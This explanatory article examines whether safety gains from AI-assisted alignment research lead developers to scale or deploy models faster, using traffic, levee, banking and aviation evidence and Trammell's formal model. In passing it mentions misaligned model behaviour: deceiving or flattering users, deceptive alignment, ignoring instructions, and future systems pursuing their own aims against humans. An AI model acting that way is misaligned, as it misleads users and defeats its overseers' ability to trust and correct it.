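# Are alignment gains from AI help spent on faster AI scaling?

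## What does it mean to spend a safety gain on faster scaling?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their models improve mainly through scaling, which means training a new model with more compute (processing power from specialised chips in data centres), better methods, or both. Alignment is the problem of getting these models to pursue the goals people intend, and of knowing that they do. A model that deceives its users, or flatters them when it should correct them, is misaligned in a small way. The larger worry is that future systems could pursue their own aims against human resistance.

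In AI-assisted alignment research, agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) now write code, run experiments and propose new training methods. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent worked on one known fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, and the best training methods they found reduced it significantly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches the longer-term plan for such agents, in which each generation helps to establish that the next, more capable one is safe, and people hand over more of the research as the agents improve.

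Better alignment research makes it safer to build a stronger model, and a developer that feels safer may build one sooner. Doing so uses up some of the safety that the research created. This is called risk compensation, where people take more risks because a protection has made an activity safer.

Face masks are an everyday example of people spending part of a safety gain. In a 2021 experiment reported in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), experimenters asked pedestrians on the streets of Paris for directions, sometimes wearing a surgical mask and sometimes not. Every conversation began at a distance of one metre, and the pedestrian could then step closer. Pedestrians stood about 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In the researchers' model of contagion, the shorter distance never cancelled the mask's protection,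 even under assumptions unfavourable to masks, including that a mask only halves the risk.

Compensating is different from no longer caring. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of how HIV researchers use the idea, separates it from disinhibition, the state of a drunk person who has stopped minding the danger. Someone who compensates still minds, and trades some safety for something else they want. (The idea owes much of its fame to the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules, whose results the same critique calls erroneous.)

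### The offset share

A safety gain is the fall in risk that an improvement would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. The offset share is the fraction of that gain that changed behaviour takes away:

offset share = 1 − (realised fall in risk ÷ fall expected with behaviour unchanged)

Suppose a developer's current model has a 10 percent chance of causing a serious accident over the coming year, and a new alignment technique should cut that to 5 percent. Reassured, the developer trains a stronger model, and the risk for the year ends at 8 percent. The risk has fallen by 2 points instead of the expected 5, so the developer has offset 1 − 2/5, or 60 percent, of the gain. This offset share would be zero if the risk had ended at 5 percent, 100 percent at 10 percent, and 140 percent at 12 percent, where the developer would be running more risk than before the technique existed. The share can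 also be negative. If work on the technique alarmed the developer into extra caution and the risk ended at 4 percent, it would be minus 20 percent. Some studies during the pandemic reported a similar response to a safety measure, finding that people kept further away from others who were wearing masks.

Energy economists use the same formula to calculate what they call the rebound effect. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours. If its owner runs it longer and uses 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10 percent.

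Unlike electricity use, the risk from an AI model can't be read off a meter, so both falls in the formula are estimates, and the expected fall is for a scenario that never happened. Both must also cover the same period. Otherwise, a developer that trains its next model six months early will look safer or more reckless depending on when the year ends. When the expected fall is small, the share becomes almost meaningless. For example, if the expected fall is 0.2 points, an error of 0.2 points in the final estimate changes the share by 100 percentage points.

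The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, compares a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed, with its "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The distance between them is the safety margin. Safety research extends the safety range. The margin grows by the whole gain if the developer leaves its frontier where it was, and returns to its old size if the developer moves the frontier out by the same amount. "Safely" means meeting some fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure, so a developer can also lose its estimated margin by discovering that it had overestimated its safety range.

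### Ways to spend a gain

The most direct way to spend a safety gain is to train a stronger model sooner, which is scaling in the strict sense. For example, a developer may have planned to delay its next training run until it could control some fault in its models. Once it can control the fault, it starts the run.

A developer can also spend the gain on a model it already has, by releasing it to more users or giving it more autonomy, such as letting it make purchases or change files without a person approving each step. Carlsmith counts this as moving the frontier too, because his measure of capability includes what people allow a system to do as well as what it can do. Philip Trammell's essay *Notes on risk compensation*, the fullest treatment of the single-developer case, gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a possible real example. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers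 and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This makes models more reliable, so Trammell suggests it may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

It is harder for outsiders to see when a developer gives a model more freedom inside the company. Once tests suggest that the model behaves well, the developer might let it work unattended on the company's code and training systems, months before any customer uses it.

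Finally, a developer can loosen other safeguards. It might drop a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or shorten testing before release, because it believes the model itself is now better behaved. The mask experiment fits this case most closely. Keeping one's distance is a safeguard, and people relaxed it because they had the protection of a mask.

### Other explanations for the same numbers

If a new safety technique was expected to cut a risk from 10 to 5 percent but the risk falls only to 8, the developer may have felt safer and sped up, or it may have cut its own safety research because a university supplied the technique. In the second case, it builds no stronger model but understands its existing one less well. This is called crowding out, where a developer does less safety work of its own because others have done more. Trammell separates it from risk compensation with a simple set-up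 in which outsiders do some safety work, and the lab chooses how much to add and how capable a system to deploy. More work by outsiders can lead the lab to do less of its own, which is crowding out, or to choose more capability, which is risk compensation. A lab could easily do both at once. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because a company that shortens its pre-release tests loosens a safeguard and cuts its safety work in one decision.

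Capability spillover happens when a safety technique itself makes the model more capable or more useful, even if nobody changes their mind about risk. RLHF is again the standard example. Besides reassuring developers, it may have helped them build more capable systems, a possibility Trammell keeps separate from his own argument. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and asks safety researchers to report them alongside their safety results, so that readers can see whether total risk went down.

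Risk compensation could also occur with almost no spillover into capabilities. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a model's internal states, includes a questionnaire in which the researchers judged that their work did not broadly improve general capabilities, because it leaves the underlying model fixed and only nudges its behaviour. Asked how the work might still make dangers arrive sooner, they answered that people may become less concerned about deceptive alignment (a model that behaves well in order to hide other aims), and that developers or countries may race harder as a result. They raised this as a possibility and gave no evidence that it had happened.

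Some scaling would have happened anyway. Suppose the developer had already ordered the chips and set the date, and would have trained the stronger model with or without the technique. The technique lowers that model's risk from 13 percent to 8 percent, so it delivers its full 5 points and the true offset share is zero. Comparing only the risk before the technique and the scaling with the risk after both would still give an offset share of 60 percent.

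A reader who replied to Trammell's essay argued that people can compensate for a safety gain only if fear of an accident was holding them back. The reader saw no such restraint among developers and thought it might never come. Trammell agreed that there was not much restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance of that changing. If he is right, the offset share can change over time, and an estimate from a period of full-speed development is a poor guide to a later period in which developers are holding back.

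### What evidence would separate them

Risk compensation depends on people believing they are safer, so the best evidence is what the decision-makers believed. In a companion virtual-reality experiment, Aranguren and colleagues asked each participant to estimate the chance of infection with and without the mask. The more a participant's estimate fell with the mask, the closer that participant moved. Where the estimate did not change, the researchers found no credible change in distance. For an AI developer, the equivalent evidence would be internal documents or release criteria showing that a training run was waiting on a safety result, together with a date that moved when the result came in. A safety result that was later discredited would be an even better test, because if plans then slowed again, that would show that belief in the result had sped them up.

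Each rival explanation calls for different evidence. If crowding out is happening, safety staff and the compute set aside for safety should both fall after outsiders publish. Spillover is the easiest to measure, because researchers can test the same model's general ability with and without the technique. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns about the safety tests themselves. A safety score that closely tracks general capability will probably rise as models get stronger, so a rise is weak evidence that a new technique produced any safety gain to spend. To identify scaling that was coming anyway, researchers can check the dates on chip orders and construction contracts. Those that predate the safety result cannot be a response to it, unless the developer was counting on the result in advance, which is possible and hard to rule out.

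A correlation between safety measures and risk-taking is weak evidence that one causes the other. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) matched every speeding ticket that the Israeli police recorded in 2018 to the car model involved, for 2.6 million cars. Models with warning systems, such as an alert for drifting out of lane, collected more tickets. But when the researchers used parking tickets as a sign of how prone a model's drivers were to break rules, the association held only for models whose drivers were prone to break them. The alerts may have led these drivers to speed more, or people who already drove fast may have chosen cars with alerts. Likewise, the developers with the most safety research may be the ones most eager to scale, for reasons unrelated to feeling safe.

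Timing can mislead in the opposite direction. Trammell points out that others respond to safety work only after a lag, so a researcher who published a safety paper last month and sees no acceleration has learned very little about whether the paper will lead to faster scaling.

### When spending a gain does harm

Spending a safety gain on faster scaling is not necessarily a mistake. Gillingham and colleagues argue that a household that runs its efficient air conditioner for longer is more comfortable, and that society is worse off only if the extra pollution outweighs that comfort. The developer in the example above ends the year with less risk than it started with and a more capable model, which could be worth the 3 points of safety spent on it.

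Spending a safety gain on faster scaling goes wrong most plainly when the developer overestimates the gain. Suppose a technique cuts the risk from 10 percent to 9, but the developer believes the new risk is 5 percent. The developer then trains the stronger model, which adds 3 points, and runs a 12 percent risk while believing it is 8. Because the true gain was only 1 point, the offset share is 300 percent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-assisted research is especially prone to this error. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm to see whether it would, so they must rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how informative those are. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Agents built from the same model may also share blind spots, in which case many agreeing studies are much weaker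 evidence than their number suggests. The paper describes what could go wrong but does not measure how often it does.

Overconfidence does not necessarily make compensation worse. Trammell considers a lab that always believes twice as much safety work has been done as actually has. This lab takes too much risk throughout, but in his model a further improvement moves the actual risk in the same direction as it would for a lab with accurate beliefs. Compensation gets worse when a lab overrates the new technique in particular.

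A developer can also knowingly spend more than the whole safety gain, scaling so much faster that total risk rises. Trammell remarks that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements made flying worth the danger, and so led to more accidents in total. His formal model allows the same outcome with a single developer that judges the risk correctly and has no rival. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive model of safety and competition, notes that competition often makes the effect larger.

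An AI catastrophe would harm people who had no part in the decision to take the risk and perhaps little share in the profits, whereas aeroplane passengers accepted the risk of flying for their own benefit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how developers that do not bear all the harm from misalignment may cut spending on safety in favour of performance, to raise their chance of being first. Even a company that has estimated the risk correctly can therefore make a trade that is sensible for itself but bad for everybody else.

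How much this matters depends on whom the developer is trying to satisfy. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* starts with a developer that shares an outside critic's values and beliefs and whose only constraint is time. That developer will choose the safety measures that reduce risk most for the time they take, and better techniques help it do so. A developer that adopts safety measures to placate regulators, the public or its own staff will choose whichever measures placate them, and these may do little about the risks that concern the critic.

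## How much of a safety gain was given back in other fields?

Most evidence on risk compensation comes from traffic, where accidents happen often enough to count. Traffic estimates of the share of a safety gain lost to riskier behaviour range from zero to 100 percent. Some of this variation is real, because people respond differently to a seat belt and a racing harness. The rest arises because it is hard to estimate how far risk would have fallen if nobody had changed their behaviour.

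### Car safety rules and seat belts

In 1966 the United States introduced its first federal safety rules for cars, which required seat belts and other devices in all new vehicles. Engineering studies implied that there would have been 20 percent more road deaths without them. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to deaths in the years before the rules and used it to project how many people would have died later without the rules. Actual deaths roughly matched the projection, so his 1975 study concluded that virtually all of the expected safety gain had been offset. The devices seemed to have saved some people inside cars, while more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents became more common. Drivers who felt safer and drove faster would produce this pattern.

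The result depends heavily on the projection, and economists who changed the data or the model got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but much less than the devices' direct benefit. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found an effect large enough to matter but could not estimate it precisely. Another objection was that Peltzman had grouped car occupants with motorcyclists, whom the new devices did not protect. A reanalysis that separated the two groups found no sign of riskier driving.

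Peltzman now calls the study "a primitive piece of work". In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept the basic theory and disagree only about how large the response is in particular cases.

Seat-belt laws offered a cleaner test, because American states passed them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared belt use and road deaths across all the states from 1983 to 1997. People who expect danger are more likely to buckle up, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the laws produced. Deaths inside cars fell by about 1.3 percent for each 10 percent rise in belt use. Belts don't protect pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so more of them should have died if belts had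 made drivers careless. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in these deaths. A simple comparison that ignored the differences between states did show an increase, which may explain some earlier findings of compensation.

The same study shows how the offset formula can mislead. The federal government expected that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 5,536 lives a year. Cohen and Einav estimated 1,500 to 3,000. With those numbers, the formula gives an offset share of 46 to 73 percent. But there was no clear sign that drivers had become more dangerous to others, so an overly high federal forecast probably explains much of the shortfall.

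Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers instead of whole states. Of the 1,307 Washington State drivers in their sample between 1992 and 1996, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had probably used the extra safety to make faster trips.

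That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the study did not measure speed and its original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had expected early airbags to cut the chance of injury by 20 percent. Even if every car in those 16 accidents had gained an airbag, a 20 percent cut would have meant about three fewer injuries, which is too few to detect. Airbags also do not prevent collisions, so drivers who had not changed their behaviour would have had as many as before.

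### Anti-lock brakes, racing cars and helmets

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. In the 1980s a Munich taxi company had them in some of its cars but not others. Over three years the taxis had 747 accidents, and the cars with anti-lock brakes had no fewer than the others. Observers posing as passengers, who did not know which cars had the new brakes, rated the driving. Drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply, kept to their lane less well and left themselves less room. This is some of the best evidence for a complete offset, because researchers saw both the unchanged accident rate and the behaviour that could explain it.

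In the United States, too, anti-lock brakes improved safety much less than engineers had promised. The road-safety regulator NHTSA reported that cars with them had more single-vehicle crashes, almost enough to cancel their advantage in other crashes. Faster driving was one suggested explanation. Drivers who could now steer in an emergency may also have steered off the road, which would offset the safety gain without any risk compensation.

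Car racing removes many of the differences that make ordinary traffic hard to study, since the cars are similar, the drivers are all skilled and the safety equipment is compulsory. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, using data from 1972 to 1993. Their main estimate, as quoted in *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), was that a 10 percent improvement in car safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving. If accidents rise in proportion to recklessness, injuries fall by about 8.2 percent instead of 10, so 18 percent of the safety gain is lost. *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that total injuries still fell. Data from 662 races between 1994 and 2013 put the rise in recklessness as high as 3.8 percent for the same improvement,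 which would offset about a third of the gain.

In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied one large change to NASCAR's rules. Ross (2009) identifies it in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* as the introduction of the HANS device, a restraint that protects a driver's head and neck in a crash. Accidents on the track increased, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews, who were not wearing the device.

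Formula One drivers may have given back the entire safety gain. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Cyclists seem to give back much less. The 2019 review *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, covered 23 studies of whether people ride more dangerously in a helmet. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three were mixed, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely than other cyclists, but cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets.

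### Levees, banks and air traffic

Public authorities and companies resemble AI developers more than individual drivers do, because they plan years ahead and employ people to assess risk.

Levees, the embankments that keep rivers off low-lying land, make floods less likely, and people then build on the land behind them. Geographers call this the levee effect. Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100. Expected damage falls by 80 percent if the property behind the levee stays the same. If the value of that property grows fivefold, expected damage returns to its old level, with floods that are rarer but much more destructive.

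Congress approved new levees for New Orleans after a hurricane flooded the city in 1965. The planning scholar Raymond Burby later reported that 79 percent of the project's claimed benefits were to come from new development on the protected land. Hurricane Katrina broke through the defences in 2005 and flooded neighbourhoods that had grown up behind them. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, because authorities tend to build levees where they expect a city to expand.

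Banks can reduce their risk by selling some of their loans and buying others, so that they depend less on any single industry. Cebenoyan and Strahan, in *Risk management, capital structure and lending at banks* (2004), compared American banks that did both with banks that did neither or only one. Among banks of the same size, with the same capital and the same kinds of lending, those that did both were safer. But the banks that did both also held less capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) and made more loans to businesses, which are riskier than most of what a bank holds. Cebenoyan and Strahan concluded that better risk management would probably make credit easier to get but would not make banks safer, which amounts to an offset of about 100 percent.

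The comparison cannot fully separate cause from effect, since a bank that already wanted to lend more aggressively had a good reason to take up loan trading. It is still relevant to AI, because a developer that already wants to scale has a similar reason to invest in alignment and may be counting on the gain before it arrives.

Aviation authorities deliberately used a safety gain to fit more aircraft into the same airspace. For decades, aircraft flying above 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, because altimeters that measure air pressure are less accurate in thin air. Better altimeters and autopilots made that distance unnecessarily large, so authorities halved it to 1,000 feet, over the North Atlantic from 1997, in Europe in 2002 and in the United States in 2005. The number of usable levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet rose from 7 to 13, so more aircraft could fly at the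 heights where they burn least fuel.

When the authorities did this, they required the risk from aircraft losing their vertical separation to stay below 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, and no more than half of that could come from faulty height-keeping equipment. Airlines needed approval for each aircraft, and monitoring stations measured how closely aircraft kept to their assigned heights. This limit is a risk ceiling, which lets traffic grow as long as the risk stays below it.

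Even here the estimate could be wrong. In some later years, monitors of the North Atlantic put the total vertical risk above the target, mainly because of pilot and controller errors. Better altimeters had justified the closer spacing, but they could not prevent a misheard instruction from putting an aircraft at the wrong level.

Aviation engineers could measure the height errors of thousands of aircraft and calculate how often two would come too close. AI developers can't measure their safety margin this way, so a developer that tries to give up only the excess has to guess how much there is.

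### Do people return to a fixed level of risk?

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made the strongest claim about offsets. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person has a target level of risk, which depends on what they gain from danger and what they lose by caution. People change their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches this target. A seat belt lowers the risk but doesn't change the target, so drivers eventually take enough extra risk to cancel the safety gain. The theory implies that the offset share is always 100 percent in the long run, and that only measures that change the target, such as rewards for driving without accidents, can save lives.

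Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right fits the theory well. *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* reports that motor insurance claims fell by 40 percent for six weeks before returning to normal, and that road deaths were back to their earlier level after two years. Drivers apparently became careful when the roads felt dangerous and relaxed as they got used to them. This is good evidence that perceived danger affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence that drivers aim for a fixed level of risk, because practice also reduced the actual danger of driving on the right.

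Most researchers reject the strong form of the theory, and the seat-belt results are a good reason to reject it. Wilde's theory implies that a safety device cannot permanently lower deaths unless it changes how much risk people want. It also requires drivers to notice small changes in a very small risk, although most people drive for a lifetime without seeing a fatal crash. Winston and colleagues cite O'Neill and Williams, who wrote in 1998 that studies had repeatedly refuted the hypothesis.

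Defenders can reply that the target applies to a whole population over time, so deaths per mile are the wrong measure. Cohen and Einav's data offer some support for this. From 1983 to 1997, American road deaths showed no clear trend, while deaths per mile fell as people drove more. But the population was also growing, so deaths per person fell too, and by the early 2010s they were less than half of what they had been in the early 1970s. The theory can explain that decline only if the target was also falling, and if the target can be adjusted after the fact, the theory makes no prediction.

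Drivers can compensate for a safety improvement without aiming for a fixed level of risk. In the economic account that Winston and colleagues use, a driver wants both safety and speed, and an airbag lets the driver have more of each. Most drivers would take some of both, though some might take the whole benefit as safety or as speed. A driver could in theory even end up less safe than before, so evidence is needed to determine the size of the offset.

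### Is a missing effect absent or only slow?

One objection to studies that find no compensation is that people may need years to discover how much protection they have. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, tested this by repeating Cohen and Einav's analysis with 22 more years of data, up to 2019. They still found little evidence that pedestrians and other people outside cars became more likely to die. Laws that let police stop a car solely because someone was unbelted cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Four or more years after such a law took effect, deaths outside cars were slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

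Some of their other calculations did show an increase. When they gave more weight to states with larger populations, three of four versions linked upgrading from a weak belt law to a stronger one with more deaths outside cars. These exceptions keep the question open, but they are a small part of the results, and delay is no longer a convincing explanation for the main finding.

A study can also find no effect because its test was too weak to detect one. Cohen and Einav estimated that a 10 percent rise in belt use cut deaths outside cars by about 0.4 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of nearly 3 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. There were roughly 5,000 such deaths a year, so a 2 percent rise would mean about 100 more. The same rise in belt use prevented about 450 of the 35,000 yearly deaths inside cars. The data are therefore consistent with some harm to people outside cars,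 but not with enough to cancel the benefit.

Both sides rely on null results. Winston and colleagues found no change in injuries and interpreted it as a full offset, while Cohen and Einav found no change in pedestrian deaths and interpreted it as no offset. Cohen and Einav's interpretation is safer because they also found the benefit inside cars, so their data were good enough to detect an effect of about the expected kind. A study that finds no change in anything may just have been too small to detect one.

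For levees, delay is a much better explanation. A study done two years after a levee was finished would find almost no new building behind it, because houses and roads are added over decades. How long researchers should wait before measuring depends on what people have to change.

### What makes an offset large or small

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) noted that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure set off a response. In 2000 the traffic researcher James Hedlund proposed an index, which the Flemish road-safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006) included in its review of the subject. The index covers whether people notice the protection, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to take more risk and whether they can. The studies above support these conditions and suggest two more, about who gets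 hurt and how often accidents happen.

**Whether people notice the protection.** A driver feels anti-lock brakes working at every hard stop but may never see an airbag open. This could help explain why the Munich drivers changed so much, although airbags and brakes differ in other ways too. On this condition, we would expect AI developers to compensate a lot, because they run the tests themselves and employ some staff to report whether a safety technique works. The comparison fails where a test score rises without a real gain in safety, because the developer may not notice the problem as quickly as a driver usually notices faulty brakes, if at all.

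*Notes on risk compensation* suggests that racing drivers seem to take more risks in response to safety improvements than ordinary drivers do, and ordinary drivers more than pilots, mainly because of how much each group gains by taking more risk. Driving slightly faster can win a race, but it saves a commuter only a few minutes, and an airline would gain very little from flying as recklessly as possible. Once a plane is safe enough to use, further improvements mostly make flying safer rather than being offset by riskier flying.

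Frontier AI looks more like racing, because a more capable model can bring in more customers and being first may be worth a great deal. But safety is not always what limits a developer. If its chips are all in use and it cannot get more electricity, a safety gain will not make its next training run larger, though it could still affect how widely the developer deploys its current model.

People take more risk when others bear the harm. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and found that car insurance led to more road deaths, because insured drivers had less to lose from an accident. In Munich, the taxi company later made drivers pay part of the repair costs, and accidents fell.

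Offsets are not always larger when strangers bear the harm. If a driver cares nothing about pedestrians, a softer car bonnet that protects them gives the driver no reason to speed up, because danger to pedestrians was never a reason to slow down. Likewise, safety research by others would not change the plans of an AI developer that ignored harm to the public.

Real developers are somewhere in between. They have some reason to fear accidents, which can lead to lawsuits, regulation, lost customers and concern among their own staff, but most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on others. A technique that prevents embarrassing failures could therefore lead developers to scale much faster, even if it does little to prevent catastrophic ones. In NASCAR, the HANS device protected only the driver, while the extra accidents also endangered people in the stands.

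**How fast behaviour can change.** A driver can speed up within seconds, and pedestrians in the Paris mask experiment adjusted their distance during a single conversation. AI developers can loosen a filter, raise a usage limit or give an agent more permissions within days, but a larger training run may need chips and power that take months or years to arrive. Developers should therefore respond to a safety gain in deployment before they respond in scaling, and a study that stops after a few months could detect the change in deployment but miss the change in scaling. The comparison with levees is imperfect because a developer can withdraw a model from customers much faster than a city can move a neighbourhood, although it cannot recall a model that it has released for anyone to download.

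**People can learn how safe they are if accidents are frequent enough.** Drivers who overestimate their brakes can learn from near misses and minor crashes. Where accidents are rare, people can go on believing they are safer than they are. A town behind a levee, for example, may go two generations without a flood. *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* counts only eight full-time drivers in NASCAR's top series by 2015 who had raced in the years when drivers still died on the track.

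Drivers who take too much risk usually survive to become more careful, and other drivers can learn from those who die. AI developers see small failures all the time, such as a model that deceives a tester or ignores an instruction, and can learn from them much as drivers learn from a skid. But small failures may reveal little about large ones, and a developer that draws the wrong lesson may have no accident to correct it until one too severe to recover from.

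## When would a single developer give back part, all or more than all of a gain?

The traffic studies mostly disagree about whether drivers gave back some or all of a safety gain. The model in Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), which is simple enough to work through by hand, shows when a single AI developer would give back more than all of a gain. Under other assumptions, the developer gives back only part of the gain, or none.

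### The model

People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which covers both how capable its system is and how widely deployed. The order matters because a developer that had to choose C first could not respond to the safety work.

The system then either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, or proves safe. Trammell calls the chance that it proves safe the probability of survival, P:

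P = exp(−C/S)

Survival is certain when C is zero. It becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises, and doubling both leaves its probability unchanged.

If the system proves safe, the developer gets a value of C + k, where k is the value of life without the system relative to catastrophe, which counts as zero. When a reader objected that some uses of AI are obviously harmless, Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is certain to be safe, so "life without the system" may include a lot of AI. He measures C by its value to the developer, so raising C from 1 to 2 could take a small technical advance or an enormous one.

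The developer wants the highest expected value, which is the chance of survival times the value of surviving:

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small step up in C raises the value of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. It therefore chooses

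C = S − k

or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. Putting this choice into the survival formula gives

P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

When k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so more safety work makes catastrophe more likely.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the developer picks C = 1 and has a 61 percent chance of survival. Outsiders then double the safety work to S = 4. Survival would rise to 78 percent if the developer left C at 1, but it picks C = 3 and survival falls to 47 percent. Risk rises by 13 percentage points instead of falling by 17, which is an offset share of about 178 percent.

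Doubling safety (S) halves the rate at which extra capability (C) reduces the chance of survival, so the developer keeps adding capability until C + k has doubled, from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples, from 1 to 3. This is a larger increase than the doubling of safety, so the system is more dangerous than before.

With k = 0, the developer thinks life without the system is as bad as catastrophe. Doubling S then makes it exactly double C, so its chance of survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work anyone does, and the offset share is 100 percent. A developer gives back just part of the gain only if it thinks life without the system is *worse* than catastrophe. With k = −1, doubling S from 2 to 4 raises the chance of survival from 22 to 29 percent. It would have reached 47 percent with C unchanged, so the offset share is about 75 percent. Trammell presumes that k is normally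 positive, and few developers seem likely to be exceptions.

### Safety work as a cut in the price of capability

Trammell compares safety work to research that makes carrots cheaper to grow. Shoppers will probably buy more carrots, but they may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. Shoppers who like a fixed mix of the two in a stew will spend some of the savings on potatoes, while those who see them as much the same will switch from potatoes to carrots.

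In the model, capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. The developer wants both, but more capability means a lower chance of survival. Safety work reduces how much that chance falls for a given increase in capability. After S doubles from 2 to 4, the developer could double C to 2 and still have its old 61 percent chance of survival. When k is positive, survival is worth something even without the system, so a large amount of either capability or survival can make up for less of the other. The developer then behaves more like the second shopper and increases capability so much that its chance of survival ends up lower than before the safety work.

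The exact percentages depend on the shape of the survival curve. Trammell also tries P = 1 − C²/S, and a developer with k = 0 again has a fixed chance of survival, but it is 67 percent. He lists S/(C + S) as another curve that gives the same results, which seems to be a mistake. With that curve, the expected value keeps rising with C whenever S is above k, so the developer would never stop raising C.

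A developer with more to lose gives back a larger share. If k is 1.5, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers survival from 78 to 54 percent, an offset share above 300 percent. This developer is still safer at both values of S than one with k = 1, but it had more restraint to give up because it had been holding back more. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) finds something similar in a model of people protecting themselves from accidents, where stronger risk aversion makes the offset larger relative to the direct benefit.

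When S doubles, the developer with k = 1 is better off by its own standards, as its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89. In *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, Hoy and Polborn (2014) prove more generally that if people's choices affect nobody else, a better safety technology always leaves them better off by their own standards, whatever happens to the accident rate.

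A member of the public may see it differently. Suppose they get the same benefit from the system but value life without it at 9 instead of 1. Their expected value then falls from 6.07 to 5.67, and it would have been 9 if nobody had built the system.

### What happens when capability has a limit

So far the developer could always gain by adding capability. In practice, larger systems cost more, so at some point a developer would stop even if there were no danger. Trammell represents this by capping C. With k = 1 and a cap of 3, the developer reaches the cap at S = 4 and stays there.

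| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 3 | 61% |
| 12 | 3 | 78% |

The chance of survival falls with each improvement in safety work up to S = 4, then rises. Beyond that point, the developer keeps all of every gain, but it needs S = 6 to regain the 61 percent chance of survival it had at S = 2. Trammell expects this U shape to be typical when k is positive and capability has a limit.

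He doubts the turn is as sharp as in the table. Just below the point where a developer would stop anyway, a little more capability is worth almost nothing, so even a small danger is a reason to stop slightly earlier. A safety gain would then always lead to at least a little more capability, though perhaps too little to matter.

How much a developer gives back therefore depends on how far safety worries are keeping it below its limit. Trammell's example of a large gap is heroin. Far fewer people use heroin than drink alcohol, largely because heroin is so dangerous. Trammell thinks that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, more people might eventually take it than now drink, and it could kill more people than it does today.

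Nobody yet knows where AI developers are on the U. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that no one has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, so S is unknown for any real company. Trammell writes that he doesn't know whether the effect is large or small in AI.

### When the developer misjudges its safety

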